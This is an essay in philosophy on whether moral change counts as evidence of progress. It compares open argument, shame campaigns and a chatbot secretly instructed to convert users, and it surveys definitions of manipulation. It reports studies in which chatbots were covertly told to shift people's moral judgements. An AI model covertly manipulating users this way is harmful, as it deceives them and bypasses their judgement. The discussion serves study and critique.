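# Rational persuasion and manipulation as a test of which moral changes count as progress

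## Why does it matter how people came to change their moral views?

A moral change is any shift in the moral beliefs of a person or a society, and moral progress is a moral change for the better. Moral realists, who think that some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes about them, add that progress brings people closer to those truths. Most people can name changes that they regard as progress, usually starting with the end of slavery, but it is much harder to say how anyone could tell that a change is progress. One proposal, the process test, is to count a moral change as evidence of progress only if it came about in the right way.

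Suppose that, over twenty years, most people in a country come to think that farming animals for food is wrong. This might happen through open argument, in which farmers, vets, philosophers and cooks debate the question in newspapers and at dinner, everyone can hear the other side, and the critics of farming slowly win. It might happen through a campaign of fear and shame, in which films hint that meat will poison people's children and neighbours stop inviting families that still serve lamb. Or each person might talk in private with a chatbot whose operator has instructed it to convince them. The final opinion polls would look the same in all three cases, and the new view could be right or wrong. Readers who are certain about this question can substitute a moral question they are unsure about.

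There is already a small real-world example of the chatbot version. In *Changes in attitudes toward meat consumption*, Karakaş and Jaeger (2025) had 101 people talk briefly with ChatGPT-4o and compared their attitudes before and after. Afterward, the participants were less committed to eating meat and less inclined to think it necessary or natural, though they found it no less normal or nice.

"The right way" might mean meeting four conditions, called the process criteria. Reliance on reasons means that people changed their minds because of considerations that bear on whether farming animals is wrong, such as what the animals feel. Transparency means that they knew who was trying to influence them and to what end. The influence should also not have exploited biases, such as the common reluctance to be the odd one out at the table. Finally, people should endorse the change on reflection, knowing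 how it happened. The open argument seems to do well on all four. The campaign of fear and shame is public enough but works through the fear of exclusion, and the chatbot might offer excellent reasons while its operator hides the instructions. Several of these judgements rely on the notion of manipulation, which is influence that is neither coercion nor rational persuasion (changing someone's mind by offering reasons or evidence that they can assess) and that misuses or evades a person's judgement. Philosophers dispute its exact definition.

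Asking only whether the new view is better than the old one is not enough, because people will answer by the standards they now have. By the end of the twenty years most people in the country hold the new view, so they will call the change an improvement however it happened. The philosopher Jesse Prinz, whose relativism Albersmeier (2022) discusses in *The Concept of Moral Progress*, regards progress in this backward-looking sense as empty, because it means only that people prefer the values they hold to the ones they have dropped. Zhou (2023), in *Moral Progress, Judgments, and Genealogy*, similarly objects that liberals who defend their judgements of progress by appeal to liberal values take for granted exactly what their opponents deny. Zhou proposes studying, one belief at a time, how each side came to produce or accept its view, and comparing how far the two histories deserve trust.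 *Vindicating Moral Progress* (2021), a post on the blog of the American Philosophical Association, adds the simpler reason that whoever knows how past improvements came about may be able to bring about more of them.

### What a bad process might spoil

People who object to the shame campaign or the chatbot may mean that the bad process stops the change from being progress, that it stops the change from being evidence of progress, or that it wrongs the people whose minds it changed. Someone can accept any one of these claims and reject the others. The process test is a claim about evidence, and it is easy to confuse with the other two.

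Some philosophers argue that progress itself requires a good process. Musschenga and Meynen (2017), in *Moral Progress*, describe an architect who happens to improve a design by changing it at random. The house is better, but they would not say that the architect has made progress in designing it. Sauer, Blunden and colleagues (2021), in their survey *Moral progress*, distinguish a broad conception, on which any morally desirable change counts, from narrow ones that exclude some. Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell hold a narrow conception, counting only improvements that people bring about by exercising or improving their moral powers. On their view, a tyrant's death from cancer makes the world better but is not moral progress.

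Albersmeier gives a case closer to the farming example. A virus makes a whole community lactose intolerant just as plant milk becomes easy to buy. The dairy industry collapses, cows no longer suffer in it, and nobody notices that drinking milk had been a moral matter. Albersmeier denies that this is moral progress, since the people involved never acted as moral agents. But Albersmeier requires only some minimal moral awareness, and the change of view need not be good enough to justify the change of practice. By that standard, people who were shamed into a new view could well make moral progress, provided that the view is right, because they at least see what they eat as a moral matter.

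The philosopher Rahel Jaeggi goes furthest in tying progress to process. She holds that progress depends on how social change happens, not on which changes happen, and that it consists in a kind of learning from experience and crisis. Sauer (2025), in *Trust the Process*, objects that such learning is neither enough for progress nor necessary. The Nazi officials at the Wannsee Conference applied what they had learned to the problem of how best to murder millions of people. The legal recognition of gay marriage gave more people access to an existing institution and required no new capacity for solving problems. These cases seem decisive against the idea that process is all there is to progress, but they are compatible with the milder idea that it is one ingredient. The remaining dispute is partly about whether to call a lucky improvement progress.

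Whether a process wrongs people is a separate question from whether the resulting view is correct or whether the process gives evidence for it. If the films in the shame campaign lied about poisoned children, they wronged the parents even if farming animals is as bad as the campaigners believe. If the citizens all knowingly and willingly agreed to adopt whichever view of farming a coin toss picked, the process would wrong nobody, but the result would be worthless as evidence.

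### Can the origin of a belief bear on its truth?

Logic teachers warn their students against the genetic fallacy, which is judging whether a belief is true by where it came from. Another post on the philosophers' blog, *Why the Genetic Fallacy Is Not a Fallacy* (2021), credits the term to Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel and gives the example of arguing that smoking bans are suspect because the Nazis had them. Overwhelming independent evidence shows that smoking does harm, and people would have found it even if the Nazi party had never existed. An admirable origin doesn't make a belief true either. As Klement (2002) notes in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, a politician whose stand on gun control loses her campaign donations may deserve praise for her courage, but that does not make her position correct.

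The warning is correct, though limited, in the farming example. Showing that a shame campaign turned people against farming animals does not show that farming them is permissible. As Klement says, even a magic eight-ball's answers are right half of the time. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, make the same point by adapting a thought experiment from the philosopher Richard Joyce. Someone believes that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discovers that the belief came from a pill designed to produce it. She should conclude that she has no justification for the belief, but not that it is false, since it could be true by coincidence.

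The origins of a belief are relevant, though, to any argument that starts from the fact that people hold it, such as "So many people have come to see that farming animals is wrong; there must be something in it." Klement reconstructs such reasoning as an inference to the best explanation: people hold the belief, the best explanation of their holding it involves its being true, so it is true. In one of his examples, the wide similarity of people's moral intuitions is taken as evidence that there are moral truths which people have somehow grasped. A critic can reply that culture or social class explains the similarity better. This reply resembles the genetic fallacy but does not commit it, because the critic concludes only that this argument for the belief has failed, not that the belief is false. Similarly, if someone had put the baobab pill in a town's water supply, a survey of the townspeople's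 beliefs about baobabs would give an outsider no evidence about baobabs themselves.

McBrayer (2018) argues in *The Epistemology of Genealogies* that there is no such thing as a genetic fallacy, because a belief's origins are only sometimes irrelevant. His best example is a driver who believes that the tank is full because the fuel gauge reads full. If a friend checks the gauge and finds it reliable, the driver's evidence gets stronger. If the friend finds that the wire between the tank and the gauge has snapped, the driver no longer has that evidence and should suspend judgement. If the friend finds that the factory fitted the float wrongly, so that the gauge reads full when the tank is empty, the driver now has reason to think that the tank is empty. An observer who hopes to learn about the ethics of farming from opinion polls is in a similar position to the driver, and the process test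 is a way to check whether the polls are a reliable guide.

The gauge also shows how limited the test is. McBrayer points out that a belief's origin cannot take away evidence that played no part in producing the belief. Someone who has read the research on pain in pigs is still justified in believing what it supports, even if a poster in the shame campaign first made them wonder.

Some philosophers expect little from inquiries into the origins of beliefs. In *The Archimedean Urge*, Srinivasan observes that everything anyone believes has contingent causes, such as where they were born and what schooling they got, and that this alone makes no belief false or unjustified. In the later *Genealogy, Epistemology and Worldmaking* (2019), Srinivasan doubts that exposing the origins of beliefs is as promising a way to attack their justification as it first seems. A defender of the process test can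 accept much of this. The test concerns what a third party may infer from the conversion, and it does not require that the converted public is unjustified in its new view. That inference depends on whether people would have converted even if the view had been wrong, not just on whether their beliefs have contingent causes.

### How much the spread of a view can show

In probability theory, an observation supports a claim to the extent that it is more probable if the claim is true than if it is false. The likelihood ratio is the first probability divided by the second, and a ratio of 1 means that the observation is no evidence. To update, an observer multiplies the odds on the claim by this ratio. In this example, the observer starts out undecided, with a prior probability (the probability before the observation) of 0.5 that the new view of farming is right, and then observes that most people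 have adopted it. The figures in the table are invented, and the last column gives the posterior probability (the probability after the observation).

| What lies behind the change | Adoption if the view is right | Adoption if the view is wrong | Likelihood ratio | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open argument | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3 | 0.75 |
| A persuader who takes up right and wrong views alike | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.5 |
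| An 80% chance of that persuader, otherwise open argument | 0.84 | 0.76 | about 1.1 | about 0.53 |
| A manipulator who promotes only views correctly judged true | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 | 0.9 |

We can picture the open argument with a hundred moral views, fifty right and fifty wrong, each debated in a similar country. The public adopts thirty of the right views and ten of the wrong ones, so an adopted view has a 0.75 probability of being right. Only twenty of the sixty rejected views are right, so an observer who saw the new view of farming fail to spread should lower its probability to a third.

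If a persuader instead succeeds nine times out of ten whether a view is right or wrong, the public will accept 45 of 50 right views and 45 of 50 wrong ones. An observer who sees the public accept a view should therefore still put its chance of being right at 0.5. The persuasion hasn't made the view less likely to be right, but the observer can no longer learn anything about it from the public.

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested a persuader of roughly this sort on a small scale in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*. They asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate on a nine-point scale how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. Each participant then discussed four of the cases with a chatbot secretly instructed to shift their rating, and four with a control chatbot that avoided the topic of morality. The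 persuading chatbot pushed for leniency if the participant's rating was above the midpoint and for strictness if it was below. The harsh ratings fell from an average of 7.5 to 7.0, and were at 6.8 two weeks later. The mild ones rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and were at 4.7 two weeks later. Ratings of the control cases did not change significantly, and participants rated the two chatbots as about equally convincing.

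The merits of a case played no part in the choice of direction. This is what makes a persuader uninformative, though the experiment could not show whether right views were easier to push than wrong ones, and shifts of this size are far from a success rate of 0.9. Extreme ratings also tend to drift back towards the middle on their own, which could explain the shifts because the starting rating fixed the direction of the push. Teng and colleagues report that additional analyses excluded this explanation, but only 26 people contributed to the comparison for stricter judgements.

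An observer will rarely know whether a persuader was at work. Suppose there is an 80% chance that one was, and that the public otherwise heard an open argument. Persuaders pick their causes without regard to merit and succeed with probability 0.9, while open argument succeeds with probability 0.6 if the view is right and 0.2 if it is wrong. The probability of adoption is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.84 if the view is right, and 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76 if it is wrong. The ratio is about 1.1, so adoption is almost as weak as evidence as it would be if a persuader were certainly at work. Because persuaders succeed more often than open arguments do, an observer who starts out 50% confident in the view should also raise their estimate that a persuader was at work from 80% to 90% on seeing the public convert. If the observer then looks into the history and establishes that there was no persuader,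 their confidence in the view should rise from about 0.53 to 0.75, even though they have learned nothing new about animals.

The manipulator in the bottom row is a problem for the process test. This hypothetical person investigates moral questions, always gets them right, and then uses fear and shame to spread only the right views. The public adopts a right view with probability 0.9 and a wrong one, which nobody is promoting, with probability 0.1. The campaign may violate every process criterion, yet its success is much better evidence that a view is right than the success of the open argument was.

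However, all of this evidence comes from the manipulator's judgement. If the manipulator used the same tricks but chose causes by tossing a coin, the probability of adoption would be 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5 for right and wrong views alike, so the ratio would drop to 1. If the manipulator always got moral questions wrong, the ratio would be one ninth, and adoption would be evidence against the view, as with the wrongly fitted float in McBrayer's fuel tank. An observer who already knows what the manipulator concluded about farming learns nothing more from the polls about whether that conclusion is right.

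The general result is in Goldman's *Experts* (2001), which deals with how a layperson should weigh the number of experts on each side of a dispute. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Write H for the disputed claim, G for the guru's believing it and F for a follower's believing it. The likelihood ratio for the two beliefs together is

P(G if H) / P(G if not H) × P(F if G and H) / P(F if G and not H).

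A blind follower believes whatever the guru believes, so both probabilities in the right-hand fraction are 1, and the follower's agreement adds no evidence beyond the guru's own opinion. The same is true of someone who agrees with the guru only 40% of the time, as long as the rate is 40% whether the guru is right or wrong. Goldman calls such people non-discriminating reflectors, and even a million of them provide no more evidence than the guru alone.

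A person's agreement counts as evidence for a claim only if they would be more likely to reject the claim if it were false than if it were true. Goldman describes two ways people can meet this condition. They may reach the belief independently of the guru, or they may listen to the guru's reasons, think of objections the guru never considered, and find that the objections fail. In a good public argument, people test each other's reasons in this second way. Such testing also provides the best argument for the process criteria, since people who attend to reasons, know who is talking to them and are not acting out of fear seem better able to reject false claims.

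That case rests on the assumption, built into the figures 0.6 and 0.2, that ordinary people arguing in the open are more likely to accept a moral view if it is right. Sharon Street, whose argument Dale and Saad summarise, denies this for realist morality. She holds that natural selection largely shaped human values and that there is no reason to think that knowing moral truths would have helped anyone to reproduce, so it would be extraordinary luck if the values matched the truths. If she is right, the open argument also has a ratio close to 1, and the test has no good process to pick out. Even if the assumption holds, a single ratio of 3 may leave the new view improbable. Somebody who began 90% sure that farming animals is acceptable should raise the probability that the new view is right from 0.1 to 0.25 after the open argument, and should still think that the public has probably got it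 wrong.

### Evidence of progress without moral truths

Realists and their critics already argue about large moral changes in roughly these terms. Sauer and colleagues report that Michael Huemer thinks the best explanation for the worldwide movement towards liberal values is that people are shedding unjustified biases and getting closer to the moral facts. Cofnas and Hopster answer that liberal outlooks attract people because they promise safety and protection, and that liberal societies are better at securing cooperation. In terms of likelihood ratios, their point is that these values were about as likely to spread as they did whether or not any moral facts supported them.

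Those who deny that there are such facts can apply the same arithmetic to a different claim. For Philip Kitcher, whose theory Albersmeier sets out in detail, morality is a social tool that people invented to remedy altruism failures, occasions on which someone fails to respond to the needs of another member of the group. Progress is an improvement in how well the tool works, so evidence of progress is evidence that a new norm remedies these failures better than the old one. The farming example fits this theory badly, because the tool is meant for relations among humans. Buchanan and Powell object that the theory cannot naturally account for moral concern for animals. Prinz would look for gains in consistency, coherence with the facts, and stability. An observer can then ask whether the public was more likely to adopt the new view of farming if it was more consistent and better informed than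 the old one. After an open argument, the answer may well be yes. Stability is a less useful sign, since a persuader who can put a view in place can presumably also keep it there.

Some anti-realist theories leave less room for the test. Street herself favours constructivism, on which the moral facts are whatever a certain procedure would yield from people's actual moral attitudes. A campaign that changed those attitudes deeply enough might also change the facts. Etiquette is the extreme case. Dale and Saad remark that nobody could debunk the rules of etiquette by tracing their origins, because people's attitudes settle them. If morality were like that, farming animals would become wrong in a country once most people there thought it was, whether argument, shame or a chatbot had changed their minds. Evidence of progress requires a standard by which a whole society could be mistaken in adopting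 a view, or at least worse off for it. Kitcher's and Prinz's standards allow for that as much as the realist's does.

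## What separates persuasion from manipulation?

Most people can recognise manipulation without being able to define it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives the example of Irving, who has failed to argue Tonya out of a plan. He might charm her, exaggerate the plan's drawbacks, make her feel guilty, warn her that her friends will reject her, nag her, or make her doubt her own judgement. People commonly call all of these manipulation, but making Tonya feel guilty may not be manipulative if her plan is seriously immoral. Moral reformers will want to claim this exception, since they usually believe that the people they address are doing something seriously immoral.

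Rational persuasion is easier to define than manipulation. McKenna (2025), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Persuasion*, borrows a definition from Thomas Mitchell and Thomas Douglas: the persuader brings someone to adopt an attitude only by giving reasons for it, the person adopts it because they recognise some of those reasons, and the persuader intends all of this. Influence that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion does not always seem to be manipulation. For example, a candidate who dresses up for a job interview gives the panel little evidence of what they are like on an ordinary day, but it would be odd to call this manipulation. Anyone defining manipulation therefore has to say what is wrong with it. Philosophers have located the fault in the means of influence, in what happens to the person influenced, or in the influencer's aims.

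### Hidden influence and pressure

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2018) defines manipulation as hidden influence. This definition best fits tricks that fail once people notice them. *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (Gorin, 2014) describes a doctor who has decided not to give a scarce treatment to a ninety-year-old patient who insists on having it. Instead of telling her that 90% of patients survive the treatment, he tells her that 10% do not, and she turns it down. Everything he said was true, but she does not know that his wording led her to refuse.

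Plenty of manipulation happens in plain sight, however. A teenager who nags for a new phone doesn't hide what they are doing or why, and estate agents who bake cookies before a viewing can charm even buyers who know the reason for the smell. Many unnoticed influences are also harmless, since people constantly rely on mental shortcuts without being aware of it. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, adds a moral objection. If influence stops being manipulation once the victim notices it, the obvious remedy is to train victims to be more alert, but restraining the manipulators might be better.

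Nagging fits better with the idea that manipulation is pressure. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King gave the example of a doctor who lets a patient know that refusing a drug will upset the doctor. The patient takes the drug without believing that it is the best course. The doctor has done more than argue, but hasn't made a threat that nobody could resist. But pressure doesn't cover every case either, because Iago puts no pressure on Othello when he poses as a friend and feeds his suspicions. Most philosophers who write about pressure claim only that it is one form of manipulation. Others define manipulation as either trickery or pressure, which covers more cases but leaves it unclear what the two have in common.

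### Bypassing reason and inducing mistakes

Some manipulation seems to depend on the victim's capacity to reason, contrary to the popular idea that all manipulation bypasses it. The idea does fit a case Gorin takes from Alfred Mele, in which a dean hires psychologists to brainwash a lecturer called Beth into working harder. Beth's reasoning plays no part in the change. But Gorin also describes a presidential candidate, privately sceptical about God, who quotes Scripture to win over religious voters. This seems manipulative, and it works only because the voters can infer from the quotations that he shares their values.

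Loosening the definition of manipulation to include any influence that isn't purely rational would make it far too broad, because it would then cover much of ordinary moral education. Parents who invoke the Golden Rule, for example, ask a child to imagine being on the receiving end, and often appeal more to feelings than to facts.

Robert Noggle's Mistake Account of 2025, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is more careful. It holds that manipulation works by inducing a mistake. Trickery leaves the victim in a faulty mental state, such as a false belief, excessive guilt, or a fixation on something unimportant. Pressure leads the victim to act against their own better judgement. Othello fits the account well, and so does a boy who knows he shouldn't smoke but gives in to his friends. But pressure may not always work this way. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk describes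 Taylor, who hates drinking but joins in because he needs his cheap room in a fraternity house. Taylor may have made no mistake, given how much rooms cost. Christian Tarsney's definition also concerns the person influenced, but depends on what they would accept if they had relevant information and time to reflect.

### Manipulating people with good arguments

In Gorin's most awkward cases, nobody makes a mistake. In one, someone plans to tell a friend an outrageous lie in two months. To win the friend's trust, they spend those months giving sensible advice and sound arguments, but they have to leave the country before they can tell the lie. The friend believed only true things, for good reasons, and would still feel manipulated on finding the plan in a diary. In another case, a politician who cares only about global warming adopts whatever other policies are popular, which Gorin stipulates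 are also correct, and argues well for them. The voters who elect her respond to good reasons, yet she has manipulated them into giving her the power to enact climate policies that most of them oppose.

Such cases suggest that the fault is in the influencer's aims. In 1996, Noggle had already defined manipulation as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the influencer's own ideals. This definition counts the ordinary fraudster as a manipulator, but not someone who passes on an error they believe themselves. But Gorin's politician isn't trying to make anyone's beliefs defective, and neither is a school cafeteria manager who puts the salad where children will grab it without thinking.

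Gorin later defined manipulation as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons. The lying friend gave good advice only because it happened to serve the plan. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that there are many kinds of reasons, and that Gorin's definition doesn't specify which kind the influence has to track. An example from Klenk shows the difficulty. Kelly knows there is ample evidence for voting for Biden, but Bart distrusts every source that might provide it. So Kelly appeals to Bart's love of donkeys, the Democratic Party's symbol. Bart does what the evidence supports, but for a silly reason, and Klenk is unsure whether Kelly has manipulated him.

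Klenk himself argues that manipulation is careless influence. A persuader wants people to change their minds because they see reasons to, and would switch methods if the current one didn't reveal any. A manipulator uses whatever works, whether or not it reveals reasons. This account covers trickery, pressure and the cafeteria example, as well as people who sulk until they get their way without planning to manipulate anyone. It also applies to software, such as tools that test two web designs against each other and automatically keep the one that sells more. The winning design may be manipulative even though nobody intended to trick the customers.

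Klenk's account seems to cover too much, though. Candidates usually wear suits to interviews to make a good impression, not to reveal reasons to hire them, so the account would make them manipulators. It would also make a manipulator of a barrister who argues soundly only because nothing else would persuade the judge. Klenk could accept both results, since he thinks manipulation is often innocent, as it can be between lovers, but then calling something manipulation would hardly be a criticism.

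### Three campaigns against animal farming

These accounts disagree about the ways a country might come to reject animal farming. Suppose the private chatbot gives only excellent reasons, which its operator believes, but the operator has secretly told it to convert people by any means that works.

| What makes influence manipulative | Open argument | Fear and shame | Private chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
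| It is hidden | No | Mostly no; people can see who shuns them | Yes |
| It applies pressure | No | Yes | No, unless it nags |
| It bypasses reason altogether | No | No; people weigh the threats | No |
| It works by inducing a mistake | Only where someone misleads | Yes, where people panic or give in against their better judgement | No |
| The influencer aims at a fault by their own standards | Not if speakers are sincere | Only if campaigners know the fears are baseless | No |
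| It deliberately fails to track reasons | Not if speakers are sincere | Yes, where campaigners choose their methods for effect | Yes |
| The influencer doesn't care whether it reveals reasons | Not if speakers want others to see their reasons | Yes, even for neighbours who shun people without thinking | Yes |

The chatbot is the hardest case because people who talk to it hear only good reasons, so whether it manipulates them depends on how much the operator's secrecy and indifference matter. Someone who asks only whether manipulation took place could decide that the shame campaign was manipulative and the chatbot was not, or the reverse, depending on which philosopher's account they use.

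Accounts of manipulation that focus on aims can give the wrong answer for the process test. A plant-milk company might hire a speaker who doesn't care about cows but presents a sound argument to an audience that checks every step and would have rejected a bad one. If the audience is as discriminating as the public in the earlier example of open argument, the likelihood ratio is still 3. A kind and honest vet might misread a study and tell everyone that it settles the matter. Her listeners trust her and would have believed her whether or not farming animals was wrong, so the ratio is 1. On Klenk's account the speaker manipulates people and the vet may not, but only the speaker's converts provide any evidence.

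The test therefore depends on how people came to accept the view, and whether they would have rejected it if it had been wrong. McKenna makes a related distinction between the kind of persuasion someone uses and the rationality of the resulting change. A factory farm film with hardly any narration may not count as rational persuasion on a strict definition, because nobody states the reasons. But viewers who come to condemn factory farming because of what they saw can still be responding rationally.

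A speaker's aims are still a clue to whether they are manipulating their audience. Few audiences can check every step of an argument, and a speaker who cares only about winning will exploit whatever the audience misses, including by mentioning only the truths that help their case. Knowing the speaker's aims helps an observer guess what the speaker would have told the audience if the view had been wrong.

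### Why harm is the wrong thing to look for

Some definitions use harm to distinguish manipulation from persuasion. *ChatGPT for President! Presupposed content in politicians versus GPT-generated texts* (2025), a linguistic study, calls communication manipulative if it benefits the speaker but harms the hearer, and persuasive if it benefits the hearer or at least does them no harm.

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, the best-known legal rule on manipulation, also makes harm a condition. The article, reproduced by the consultancy INNOQ, prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the system also appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, and leads them to a decision that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's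 network regulator, stresses in *Prohibited practices* that all the conditions must be met. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that the ban can apply even without intent to manipulate.

A legislature has good reason to ban only harmful cases, but an observer of moral change can't use harm in this way. Suppose the chatbot turns a sheep farmer against his own trade, and he sells the flock. He may have been saved from years of wrongdoing if farming animals is wrong, but he has lost his livelihood for nothing if it is fine. The observer would have to know which view is right to decide whether the chatbot harmed him, but the test was meant to help answer that question. A test based on harm could also miss someone who fools a whole country into a correct and beneficial view. That may hurt nobody, but the polls would be evidence only that the trick worked. The Stanford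 Encyclopedia of Philosophy also finds few if any defenders of the claim that manipulation is wrong only because it harms its target, since people can be manipulated for their own good.

Researchers who study AI persuasion mostly define manipulation by its process. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) separates process harm, which every attempt at manipulation causes, from outcome harm, which depends on what the victim later believes or does. It uses "persuasion" for any attempt to change beliefs or behaviour, whether rational or manipulative. Rational persuaders are open about their goals and offer facts and sound reasons, and they succeed only if these survive the other person's scrutiny. Manipulators deliberately bypass or weaken the person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting biases or misrepresenting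 information.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of research on AI risks, relies more on awareness. It defines manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal without their full awareness or understanding, and rational persuasion as using honest and rational arguments so that the person authentically endorses the new belief. The review acknowledges that the distinction is contentious in practice.

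These definitions sound alike but would classify the farming cases differently. The shame campaign is manipulation under DeepMind's definition because it exploits people's fear of exclusion. It may not be manipulation under the definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, because people know why the invitations have stopped. The chatbot's users plainly lack the awareness that the report requires. The chatbot also fails DeepMind's standard for rational persuasion because its operator hides the goal, but the sound reasons it gives can hardly be said to bypass anyone's capacity to reason. Akbulut and colleagues tested a similar case by giving a model a covert goal and telling it not to deceive anyone.

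### Manipulation by degrees

Perhaps no clear line separates persuasion from manipulation. In a 2025 book that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, Shlomo Cohen argues that manipulation is a cluster concept, meaning that no set of conditions is both necessary and sufficient for it. On his view, influence looks more manipulative the more it resembles operating a person like a machine. Getting inside someone's head, exploiting their weaknesses and keeping them uninformed each add to the resemblance and come in degrees, so Cohen places influence on a continuum with no clear boundary between manipulative and innocent cases. He also denies that manipulation is typically bad, since people use mild forms of it all the time to put others at ease. In *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, Jones and Bergen (2024) likewise doubt that a clear line always separates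 rational from manipulative persuasion.

The process test can cope with a continuum, because likelihood ratios also come in degrees, but the two scales needn't match. One of Cohen's features is how far the influence departs from what people would expect in the situation. A vegetarian who stands up at a wedding and argues flawlessly against eating meat would score highly on this feature, but that wouldn't make the argument any worse. Anne Barnhill more usefully suggests that we stop arguing about the word "manipulation" and identify the feature that led people to complain of it. An observer can then ask whether that feature made people any worse at rejecting false views.

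Marshall favours persuasion but argues in *Political Persuasion is Prima Facie Disrespectful* that even giving people reasons is often disrespectful unless something removes or outweighs the disrespect. Marshall assumes that people keep many of their political beliefs largely for personal reasons, such as staying close to family and friends, while taking pride in having thought them through. Marshall cites psychological studies to support this assumption but admits that some of the research may not hold up.

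Suppose a woman from a family of sheep farmers believes that farming animals is fine. The belief helps her get along with her parents, and she is proud of having reached it on her own. A persuader who ignores her parents and only gives her more arguments is insensitive to what she stands to lose. Telling her that she believes it only to please her father is uncivil. The persuader could instead tactfully present the case as one about what good shepherds owe their flocks, so that it never seems to threaten her family, but Marshall would call this manipulation because it covertly uses her attachments to move her. Her informed consent could remove the disrespect. Very good consequences might outweigh the disrespect without removing it, and the persuader might still owe her an apology.

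None of this makes the persuader's arguments worse. Marshall's psychological assumption is a bigger worry for the process test than the charge of disrespect. If most people hold on to moral views to keep their families and friends, they will resist correct and mistaken challenges to those views for much the same reasons. Even open argument may then do less to separate the two than a ratio of 3 suggests.

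Tactful framing might then help people reason better. McKenna discusses the proposal to present climate change to conservatives as a business opportunity, and argues that people who change their minds in response can be perfectly rational. The framing removes an obstacle to considering the evidence. The talk of good shepherds might do the same for the farmer's daughter. She would then be judging the arguments on their merits for the first time, even though the persuader would have manipulated her by Marshall's standards.

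## Is it enough that people were given reasons?

The farmer's daughter who finally considers the arguments against keeping sheep seems to meet the first process criterion, reliance on reasons. But that criterion has three readings. On the weakest, she only has to be moved by something she takes to be a reason, however silly. A stricter reading requires a good reason, one that really does count against farming animals. The strictest requires her to have heard a fair sample of the reasons on both sides. A persuader who never lies can still change her mind in a way that meets a weaker reading but not a stricter one.

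### Reasoning on a manipulator's terms

The weakest reading counts Gorin's sceptical candidate as persuading rationally, because his religious voters infer from his Scripture quotations that he shares their values. That inference is usually sensible, since a colleague who often quotes the Bible probably is religious. But a sceptic who needed these votes would quote the Bible about as often as a believer would. The quotations therefore have a likelihood ratio close to 1, which means they give the voters almost no reason to think he shares their values.

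Requiring that the reasons be good may not rule out manipulation either. Claudia Mills, whose view Gorin discusses, describes manipulators as people who knowingly pass off bad reasons as good ones. Gorin tests this description with a hypothetical case. Jacques believes that life would be meaningless without God, and that a meaningless life isn't worth living. His cousin James, who stands to inherit his money, shows him the strongest arguments for atheism he can find, and Jacques is convinced and kills himself. James exploited Jacques's existing belief that God's non-existence was a good reason for suicide, without ever presenting it as one himself. Gorin says that James gave Jacques a motivating reason, which explains the suicide, but arguably not a justifying one. Mills could extend her account to cover manipulators who use mistakes their victims have already made. But as Gorin points out,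 someone who chooses reasons only for their effect will use good ones whenever those work best.

Requiring good reasons creates a further problem for the process test, because people who disagree about farming often disagree about which reasons are good. A rancher who thinks only human suffering matters won't count the pain of pigs as a reason at all. An observer who insisted on good reasons would have to settle part of the moral question before using the polls as evidence about it. Checking whether people heard both sides requires less moral judgment, because the observer only needs to know what each side considers its best points.

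### Keeping awkward facts to oneself

Someone can also give only good reasons and still mislead. In *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, Breakey (2023) imagines Anna, who is strongly pro-choice, discussing abortion with Bob. She knows some facts about fetal development that would probably make Bob wary of her position. She thinks that reaction would be a mistake, so she doesn't mention the facts.

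Breakey calls this rational manipulation and gives five conditions for it. The persuader is trying to convince someone of a view that she sincerely believes is true and justifiable. She knows of something true that the other person might take as important evidence against the view. She deliberately leaves it out because she fears it will mislead him, and he has no compelling reason to expect her to do so. A speaker who runs out of time, or who puts her strongest points first, isn't manipulating anyone. Burying the fact in the small print counts as manipulation if the aim is to hide it. Barristers and salespeople mostly aren't manipulating anyone in this sense, because everyone expects them to argue for one side.

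Anna has a decent defence, since she said only true things, in support of what she believes, to someone who had agreed to discuss the subject. Breakey replies that Bob agreed to a different kind of conversation. Her method works only as long as he doesn't know about it, so it fails what Breakey calls a "sunlight test". It also treats his judgement as a fault to work around, when she could have told him the facts and argued about what they show. Even if she is the better reasoner, that doesn't entitle her to do his thinking for him. She may also be wrong, since people tend to overrate their own rationality, and by hiding the facts from Bob she loses the chance to hear an objection that might have corrected her.

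Breakey considers three excuses for Anna. The first is that people accept plenty of non-rational influence, such as jingles and perfume, so objecting to Anna would be inconsistent. But someone who notices a jingle can step back and think, whereas Anna has interfered with the thinking itself. The second is that Bob is responsible for his own beliefs and could have looked further, but that is hard to do when he has no idea that anything is missing. The third is that true beliefs matter, especially when lives depend on them. Breakey allows that this might justify manipulation in rare, urgent cases, but says that good consequences don't ordinarily excuse violating someone's autonomy. That answer is only as strong as the earlier arguments that Anna violates Bob's autonomy, and anyone who finds them weak will still think she did him a favour.

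Breakey discusses the philosopher Stephen John, who defends a similar view about science. John thinks that laypeople have a false, idealised picture of how scientists work, so when the "climategate" controversy exposed ordinary scientific practices, people wrongly began to doubt global warming. He concludes that experts sometimes have reason to hide how science works. Breakey objects that this treats people's beliefs as tools, and notes that John himself admits that hiding the facts may reinforce the false picture.

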